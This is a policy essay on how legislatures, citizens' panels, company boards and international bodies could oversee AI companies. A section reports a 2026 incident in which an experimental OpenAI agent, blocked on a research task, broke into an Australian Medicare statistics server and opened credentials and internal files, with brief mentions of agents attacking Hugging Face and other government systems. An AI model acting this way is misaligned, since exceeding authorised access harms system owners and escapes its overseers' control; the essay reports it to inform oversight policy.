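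| Published reasons | The agency must explain its decision | The duty often covers orders but not decisions to do nothing |
| Public comment | The agency must answer serious objections to a proposed rule | It doesn't have to accept them |
| Courts | A judge can cancel an unlawful order or enforce a clear duty | Judges rarely review a choice not to act |
| Freedom of information | The agency must release its records on request | Exemptions protect secrets, and the law doesn't cover a company's own files |

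Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending, shows how appointment and budget rules can protect an overseer from ministers. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both houses of Parliament can end it early. The prime minister needs the agreement of a senior opposition MP to propose a candidate, and a commission of MPs examines the office's budget. By contrast, the US president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time.

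Subpoenas usually work, but slowly. In 2015 a United States Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, an advertising website, over how the company screened advertisements for sex trafficking. He refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court. A judge ordered him to hand over the documents that August. With a similar delay, the model in the power-grid case would have been on sale for most of a year before a court order.

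Public comment is easy to abuse. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign paid for by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them. An agency should therefore judge comments on AI standards by their arguments and ignore how many it receives.

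Courts are better at restraining an agency than at making it act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The developer could sue over an order to stop, but a hospital that depended on the grid would probably lose if it sued the agency for not issuing one. If the law set a deadline for answering warnings, a court could enforce it.

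Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites public registers of government AI systems in Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam, but adds that citizens also need civil society groups that can make sense of the published information and explain it.

### What can go wrong when oversight is secret

Legislatures already oversee some agencies whose work they can't discuss in public. The US Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after Senator Frank Church's investigation exposed illegal spying on Americans. Committee members see classified material, mostly in closed meetings.

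Congress's intelligence committees knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and a secret court had approved it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't reveal classified information to correct it. Voters learned of the programme three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the agency's files. Until then they couldn't object to it, even though the agency was subject to a statute, a court and two committees. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

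Closed committees can still do valuable work. The Senate committee spent five years investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners and got access to more than six million pages of records. But agency employees improperly searched computers the committee's staff were using, and the CIA's director had to apologise. The committee then had to negotiate over redactions before it could publish even a summary.

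These problems would apply if the NSA reviewed unreleased AI models, as the American AI Security Act proposes. A committee with security clearances and its own technical staff could examine attack methods and trade secrets in private. The public should be able to see the rules, the number of models the agency reviewed and delayed, and the general reasons for the delays. Otherwise voters could not tell whether the agency had found no dangerous models or had not looked for them.

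### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the information and then took unauthorised actions to reach non-public material.

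The OpenAI agent's target was a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI notified the agency that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model needed no private account or password. It examined source code and opened internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

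OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw any individual's records, and Australian officials say the website is separate from the systems that handle personal claims. OpenAI's models also got into systems at New South Wales's crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

The Australian government found out slowly:

- **18 June:** The model accessed the Medicare website.
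- **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack.
- **Early September:** Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met Sam Altman, who according to Marles did not mention it.
- **10 September:** OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public Services Australia inbox.
- **11 September:** Someone at the agency read the email.
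- **15 September:** Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security.
- **22 September:** Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

The notice came 84 days after the access. For about the first eight weeks, OpenAI was unaware of what its model had done. It then waited nearly four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating first. The Australian government was also slow, taking 12 days after the email arrived to ask for details.

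OpenAI already had better contacts in Canberra. Emails released under freedom of information by the Australian industry department, DISR (2026), show that someone working for OpenAI sent officials a draft press release in December 2025. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

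### What the Australian parliament could obtain

An Australian Senate inquiry led by the Greens asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear in Canberra on 1 October. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both declined and that their companies blamed the short notice. OpenAI instead sent Kwon to a separate joint committee of both houses, which met in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to attend that hearing, but Stan reports that the joint committee never asked for him.

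Australian parliamentary committees can order people to testify and produce documents. Either house can jail a person for up to six months for contempt, or fine a company up to A$25,000. But parliament has no practical way to make a chief executive in California appear, and the fine is negligible for a company the size of OpenAI.

A legislature has more power over a foreign witness who visits the country than over one who stays abroad. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. An American software executive who had copies was staying in London, so the committee sent an official to his hotel, and the executive handed them over under threat of punishment. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, never appeared before the committee.

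In Sydney, Kwon told the joint committee that OpenAI should have informed the victims much sooner. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and now monitored models in real time during tests. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, including the New South Wales government, which it had informed of another breach within 48 hours.

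Kwon said OpenAI had found no further breaches in Australia. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The committee couldn't search either company's records to check these statements, though both may well be true. It also couldn't punish OpenAI for the breach. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This comes from Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles other outlets' reports.

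The committee did establish that the law let companies decide whether to tell anyone when their agents broke into a system. Both companies acknowledged this and said they would welcome a legal duty to report. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that on 10 November Albanese promised mandatory reporting and an AI regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

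This was a large change, because in December 2025 the government had dropped plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. As late as July 2026, Andrew Charlton, speaking for the government, said it would pursue AI safety through existing agencies and regulators, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). The breach and the publicity around it probably did more to change the policy than any parliamentary power. In its November 2024 report, a Senate committee had complained of technology companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The Australian Government (2026) did not respond to that report until 1 April 2026.

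OpenAI and Anthropic also had reasons to cooperate this time. Both wanted Australia to change its copyright laws so that they could train models there, and the government wanted their investment. Kwon might not have visited a smaller country that had nothing the companies wanted.

The joint committee published its final report at the end of November, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants independent evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". Companies that train models abroad could satisfy the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also recommends a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which could keep questioning the new regulator after public interest fades.

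Another of its proposals would stop regulators from using certain mandatory incident reports to impose penalties, although they could still penalise a company based on their own investigation. This should encourage companies to report early. But if regulators rarely find breaches on their own, a company could avoid most penalties by reporting its breaches.

Albanese's government was less open about its own reasoning. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach but had not published the full review when it announced the new policy, so journalists had to question the prime minister before they could read the details.

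### What American voters asked for

In an exit poll from the November 2026 US midterm elections, cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

These results are weak evidence of how voters want the government to oversee AI companies. The poll covered AI and data centres together, and many people dislike data centres because of the electricity and water they use. People worried about power bills, people afraid of rogue AI agents and people who wanted AI companies to grow faster could all have given the same answer. The ballot measures were about buildings, so they can't show whether voters prefer licensed auditors, a new agency or a ban on the most powerful models. Winning candidates disagreed about how to oversee AI. Abdul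 El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence, while Scott Wiener, elected to the House from California, proposes federal safety standards with independent checks.

Australian opinion is similarly hard to turn into a policy, because people who agree that AI is risky may disagree about who should control it. In an August survey by JWS Research, conducted before the Medicare breach became public, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity and 28 per cent were conflicted.

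Because of the election, Democrats will chair the committees in both houses of Congress from January and so control its investigations. Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that Senator Ed Markey has suggested it will issue many subpoenas. Democrats haven't settled who will run these inquiries. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A single panel could build expertise, whereas several competing committees might question the same executives and still leave nobody responsible for following up.

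### Citizens' assemblies and panels

A citizens' assembly can consider questions that elections don't settle. Organisers usually choose members by lottery and adjust the selection to match the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and people with opposing views, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

The best-known success was in Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's near-total ban on abortion in 2017. Sixty-four per cent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution in a 2018 referendum. In France, by contrast, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government rejected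 or weakened many of them. The members later rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Public panels on AI have had less influence. The table covers two run for public authorities and two run by companies.

| Panel | Who took part | What they concluded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 people in two juries, organised for the data protection regulator and health researchers | Accuracy mattered more than explanations in medicine, but explanations mattered more in hiring and criminal justice | The regulator used the findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions |
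| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery | Nine messages about the EU's future approach to AI | It finished after the EU had settled the text of the AI Act |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Most accepted chatbots that imitate people, as long as users know | Meta decided what to do with the results |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, voting online on rules for a chatbot | More emphasis on impartiality and accessibility than in Anthropic's own rules | Anthropic trained an experimental model on them, and later used one principle, on disability rights, in Claude 3 |

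None of these panels decided who should oversee AI companies or when a government should block a model. An assembly would be well suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful model. It would be a poor way to decide whether to block a particular release, because members might need several weekends to learn the subject.

A legislature can also require an answer to an assembly's recommendations. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked subjects for assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any it rejects. Assemblies are expensive, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons would limit how many decisions they handle. A national assembly on AI risk every few years, with a mandatory reply from parliament, would be affordable.

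### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about individual posts. The Board is the strongest evidence that a company can set up a body that sometimes overrules it. Its 21 members come from around the world. Its rulings on whether a post stays up bind Meta, and it publishes its reasons. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but can reject.

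Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Both are members of the Board, so they have some interest in its reputation. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations at least in part. In one recent case, the Board overruled Meta's removal of a video by Taiwanese authorities that warned people about scams, and Meta restored the video.

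A founding member of the Board wrote in the Just Security article *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta chose many of the first members, though the Board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for the Board, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling immediately. But Meta can still decide whether to provide more money later.

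Complying with the binding rulings places little burden on Meta, since each one concerns a single case. The company keeps control of decisions that could burden it more. In 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took it down but refused the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. Campaigners have long complained that the Board gives Meta legitimacy without interfering in its main business.

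Yoshino and Lemos recommend similar bodies for AI companies, with funding that a company can't take back and members it can remove only for cause. They compare this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority of the company's board. The trust has more formal power than the Oversight Board, but its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have some power to override it.

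The founding member accepts that a body that reacts to individual cases after the harm is too slow for AI. Meta can restore a deleted post the next day, but an AI company may be unable to undo an attack that used its model. To be useful, an AI oversight board would need binding power over decisions such as whether to delay a release. In the power-grid example, the delay would cost the company and its customers $900 million. A company seems very unlikely to hand that decision to outsiders unless the law requires it.

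Even a well-designed board wouldn't be democratic, since voters can't change its powers or members. But its practice of publishing the reasons for its decisions is still worth copying. A regulator could do the same whenever it restricted a model or decided not to restrict one after a serious warning.

### Objections to public control

Voters and legislators don't need to judge whether a test of an AI model is sound to control the overseer, and most of them couldn't. The British juries showed that ordinary people can weigh accuracy against explanation once experts have described the choice, and can reach different answers for medicine and hiring. Lack of expertise matters more when officials need a technical answer within hours, and a legislature should leave that decision to a specialist agency.

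Others fear that politics will distort decisions about safety. Australia's government reversed its position within months of a scandal, and the same rush could produce a bad law. Politicians may also protect companies whose investment they want. But a regulator without elected supervisors still faces lobbying, and the public has less chance of seeing it. Many countries handle a similar problem in monetary policy. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, while a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates and publishes its minutes. Parliament could set the level of risk it will accept from AI and leave an agency with protected leaders to apply it to each model. This would be harder than targeting inflation, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe as reliably as prices.

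The third objection, that majorities may ignore people abroad and people not yet born, is the hardest to answer. Australians couldn't vote against the American officials who had left OpenAI's agents unregulated, but they had a parliament that the company wanted to please. Patients at the hospital in Nairobi would have much less influence. A national law can at least require the overseer to count harm to foreigners and to quickly report breaches to their governments.

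Some countries have also appointed officials to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Public bodies there must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, though they can refuse to follow them. Hungary created a similar ombudsman in 2008 with stronger powers to investigate, but a new parliamentary majority abolished the separate office a few years later.

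## International bodies that exist and those proposed

A country can tell its AI regulator to consider harm to foreigners, but foreigners can't force the regulator to do so, and they have no world regulator to turn to. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. Other arrangements deal with testing, human rights, and contact between the United States and China. No international body except the European Union can demand records from an AI company or order it to stop an activity, and the EU's powers cover only its own market.

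### Why national oversight leaves gaps

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that national rules may fail to protect even the country that adopts them, because AI products, accidents and attacks cross borders. Even if Kenya passed the strictest AI law in the world, someone could still attack a hospital in Nairobi with a model that a Californian company had released under weaker rules.

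Companies can also move some of their work abroad. A developer can't escape European law by moving its laboratory, because the law applies to models it puts on the European market. But a model used only by the developer's own staff may never reach any market, so the developer could train and run it in whichever country has the rules it prefers. OpenAI is already a partner in a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. Cheap power and local investment probably explain that project better than lighter oversight does, but a strict American law would make such sites more attractive.

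Governments also fear that strict rules will help their rivals. Suppose two countries lead in AI. A country with lax rules saves its companies $10 billion a year but causes $16 billion in expected damage, split equally between the two countries. If only one country is lax, it gains $2 billion and the strict country loses $8 billion. If both are lax, each loses $6 billion. Both would be better off if both were strict, but each does $2 billion better by being lax, whatever the other does.

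President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called the race a product of the companies' own choices, not a trap. He may be right about the companies, which Sam Altman has said can slow down on their own, but a government cannot make its rival's companies slow down.

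The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to UN panel findings reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Most people affected by AI have no say in either country. The panel also found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

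A law in a large market can change how companies behave abroad. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the European Union's privacy law influenced regulation in at least 120 countries, partly because large companies wanted to keep their European customers. A country without a large market can't influence companies abroad this way.

### Five jobs for an international body

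An international body could do five different jobs. In the hospital example, it could:

1. Assess the science, by having experts report how well current models can break into hospital networks.
2. Set standards, such as a common test for developers to run before release.
3. Certify that a developer, or the country that supervises it, meets the standard.
4. Investigate incidents, by collecting logs and interviewing the developer's staff after an attack on the hospital.
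5. Enforce the rules, by imposing a penalty or getting its members to impose one.

Governments give up far more authority by letting an international body penalize their companies than by listening to its scientific advice. This is probably why most existing international AI bodies give scientific advice and do only some enforcement.

Aviation has rules for investigating incidents across borders, and they give countries rights that Australia did not have after the Medicare breach. In 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. Under the international convention on aviation, Ethiopia led the investigation because the crash happened there, and American investigators took part because an American company had designed the aircraft. The American investigators disagreed with parts of Ethiopia's final report and published their objections.

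Countries can build some of this capacity without a new organisation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is an index that grades countries on measures such as joint investigations, agreements between regulators, and procedures for enforcing rules against foreign AI providers. These measures would help Australia more than Kenya, because a regulator needs trained investigators before it can join an investigation.

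### What exists so far

| Body | Who belongs | Main job | Access to companies | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Assesses the science | No right of access | None |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Discusses rules | No right of access | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers named by some 30 countries and several international organisations | Assesses the science | No right of access | None |
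| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Develops and compares tests | Through each member's own arrangements | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, in Europe and beyond | Sets legal standards | Through each member's own law | Binds governments, but has no court or fines |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Exchanges warnings and views | Through each government | None |

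**The UN panel and the Global Dialogue.** The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve for three years, independently of governments and companies. The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, with a fuller one due in 2027. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) says the panel counted more than 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines worldwide but found that hardly anyone had tested whether they work.

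The AI panel worked quickly but had few people. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent assessment for the UN's climate panel, drawing on 14,000 papers. The literature on AI is smaller, and companies own much of the evidence, which the AI panel has no right to see. It therefore could not have found out about the message boards that OpenAI's agents were already using.

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules. Its next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

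**The International AI Safety Report** came out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Bengio also leads this report. More than 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report summarises research on what AI systems can do, their risks and possible safeguards, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. It has the same problem as the UN panel when only a company knows the important facts.

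**The network of institutes** began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In one early exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download, to see how differences in method changed the results. This is useful groundwork because certifying a model requires a test that gives consistent results across countries.

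Kenya can learn how to test models from the network's other members, but membership does not give it the right to examine an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model. China is not a member. If Australia adopts its parliamentary committee's proposal to accept evaluations through the network, the results will have legal weight for the first time.

**The Council of Europe convention** on AI opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have independent oversight to check this. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks in another suitable way. It can also exempt activities that protect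 national security.

The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. The United States signed under President Biden, but signing alone does not bind it to the terms. Parties report their progress to one another, and the treaty creates no inspectors to check their reports.

**The US-China arrangements** followed President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Arab News reported that the two governments had discussed a system before the visit for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says the United States announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on 25 September, with the next exchange due by November.

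A warning system between rival governments could stop one from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. But a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of, and Washington could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach before OpenAI itself noticed it. The other government also has to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

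### Four models from 2023

Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of institution that governments might create. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which any such institution would affect, but they openly discussed the weaknesses of each kind.

The proposed Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement, as the UN panel now tries to. Its proposers worried that governments would politicise it and that broad representation could make agreement harder. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, describes the same tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that scientists need independence from governments to be credible, but that governments ignore reports that take no account of politics.

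An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Setting international standards is slow, and a frontier model may be widely available by the time countries agree on a test for it. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading states could deal with urgent risks while a larger group works towards long-term agreement.

Of the other two models, a Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, perhaps in return for accepting safety rules. But a general AI model that can repair hospital software may also be able to attack it. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together on a large scale, as the European physics laboratory CERN does. It would need access to the companies' AI models, and could draw scarce safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

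### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues developed the standards model into a detailed scheme. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries, and leave each country to supervise its own companies. The scheme covers civilian AI and excludes systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It would work as follows:

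1. A group of states sets up the organisation and agrees on minimum standards with regulators, companies and researchers.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state has adequate laws and is able to enforce them.
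4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to them.
5. If a state stops enforcing the standards, the IAIO can withdraw its certificate, and the state loses access to those markets.

A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies on its behalf, but would still impose any penalties itself.

In the example of the two leading countries, a trade ban that cost a lax country more than $2 billion a year would remove the incentive to abandon strict rules. But it would not get the scheme started, because if both countries were lax, the first to become strict would lose $2 billion a year until the ban led the other to follow. This is a good reason to begin with a group of countries that already agree, as Trager and colleagues suggest.

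The states would also have to keep enforcing the ban against friends and important customers. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two versions, neither of which needs a treaty. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must put the restrictions into law before it can be certified, and enforcement is then automatic unless countries jointly change the rules. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

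Under the strong version, if a very large market left, other countries might decide the certificate was no longer worth having and leave too. Trager and colleagues admit that a few departures could bring down the system. They wrote in 2023, and given the American government's position in 2026, the United States seems unlikely to be a founding member.

Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because people can use a foreign model through an ordinary website, and a company may not know which models its suppliers use. The ban could also hurt defenders. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents because American tools had more restrictions.

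Countries have not yet agreed on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that they regulate similar subjects in similar terms but disagree about nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that defined general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea used a property of the model and a numerical threshold. The other 15 used a written description or the type of content a model produces. Two countries would have to agree on which models need a licence before an auditor could compare their licensing systems.

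### How the aviation agency audits states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is the closest precedent for certifying countries. It audits how well each member state supervises aviation and leaves airline inspections to the state. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes eight elements the auditors look for. The right-hand column of the table shows what each might mean for AI.

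| What ICAO expects of a state | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records | A right to examine models, staff and training records |
| Detailed operating regulations | Rules for testing, security and internal use |
| A funded authority with rules on conflicts of interest | An AI regulator whose staff hold no shares in developers |
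| Qualified technical staff | People who can test a frontier model |
| Technical guidance and tools | Computing power and up-to-date test methods |
| Licences and approvals before an activity begins | Approval before a dangerous model is trained or released |
| Continuing surveillance | Checks on models after approval, and on private auditors |
| Prompt correction of safety problems | Deadlines and penalties for developers |

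The United States would currently struggle to meet the requirements in the first and sixth rows, because federal AI testing is voluntary and companies need no approval for a release. The seventh row also applies to people who act for the regulator, whom ICAO expects states to supervise. American officials failed to supervise such people properly at Boeing.

ICAO auditors work through a standard set of questions. If they can't find enough evidence that a state complies, they record a finding, which lowers its score. For example, a state that fails 180 of 600 applicable questions scores 70 per cent. If it later corrects 30 of those failures, it scores 75 per cent. ICAO can confirm changes to laws and written procedures from its headquarters, but it sends a team to check that inspections really happen.

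The states that ICAO audited between 2022 and 2024 scored an average of 68.67 per cent. They did worst on accident investigation (56.05 per cent), and also scored poorly on resolving safety problems (57.14 per cent) and having qualified staff (63.21 per cent). The audit programme has been running for 25 years, in an industry where a crash is easy to recognise as a failure. An AI certifier would exclude most countries if it required 90 per cent, and would certify some that rarely get faults fixed if it accepted 60 per cent. States also have some control over the timing of audits, and ten audits or follow-up visits in this period took place late because the state had asked for a delay.

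ICAO has no power to ground an airline. Its members enforce its standards by deciding which airlines may fly to them. The American regulator, the FAA, places other countries in Category 1 if they supervise their airlines to ICAO standards and in Category 2 if they don't, according to its *IASA Results Definitions*. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)* explains that during talks over a country's failings, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't expand them, and they may face more inspections on the ground. If the country doesn't fix the problems in a reasonable time, the FAA recommends that the Department of Transportation suspend its airlines' permission to operate.

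Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time its airlines could not add routes to the United States, even though the FAA had rated the Mexican regulator and made no finding against any particular airline. This gave the airlines a strong reason to press their government for improvements. A similar rule for AI could lead developers to lobby for a competent regulator.

ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. Trager and colleagues recount that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the country's staff on site. Without such help, a certification system would mostly penalize countries for being poor.

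Aviation oversight had decades to develop, which AI oversight has not had. Countries signed ICAO's founding convention in 1944, and its universal audits did not begin until 1999. The great powers also had much the same goal, which was to keep passengers safe. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws lessons from the aviation and trade systems on common standards, liability and tracing accidents, but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy them, because AI changes faster and affects many more areas of life.

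### An AI counterpart to the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar agency for frontier AI. The agency would harmonise national standards, audit whether countries follow them, and monitor AI training remotely. In time, its auditors might work inside data centres.

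An outside inspector is more believable than a government vouching for itself. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared this to a lift's certificate, which passengers would trust less if the building's owner had signed it.

The nuclear system depends on a bargain that would be hard to repeat for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. The five original nuclear powers also shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the weapons. With AI, the United States and China worry mainly about each other. Each would suspect the other of using inspections to steal secrets, and Trager and colleagues say that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA this way. Their proposal would reduce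 this risk by having each country's own regulator inspect its leading AI companies.

The IAEA also depends on others for enforcement. It reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. It reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. If an AI agency relied on the Council in the same way, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, could each veto any penalty against themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of international security agreements, leaves the question of how to respond to confirmed violations for future research.

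### What the Security Council heard in September 2026

On 23 September Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Delangue and Bengio addressed the Security Council. Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support. Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating* lists his proposals as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, common standards for testing models, and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents.

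Incident notification looks the most achievable, since it requires no agreement on how dangerous AI is. It would have helped Australia if it had come with a deadline. The ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids countries from developing biological weapons by any means. That treaty has no inspection system, so verification is the part of the proposal that would make a difference, but it is also the hardest to negotiate.

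Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Both executives lead companies that would benefit if rivals had to follow the same rules. They also risked little by asking for international rules, because such rules take years to negotiate, but neither point makes the proposals wrong.

The governments disagreed about international regulation of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework, while China called for stronger regulation and cross-border emergency arrangements. Britain promised to make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said countries should develop their own expertise and share good practice. Trump had told the General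 Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

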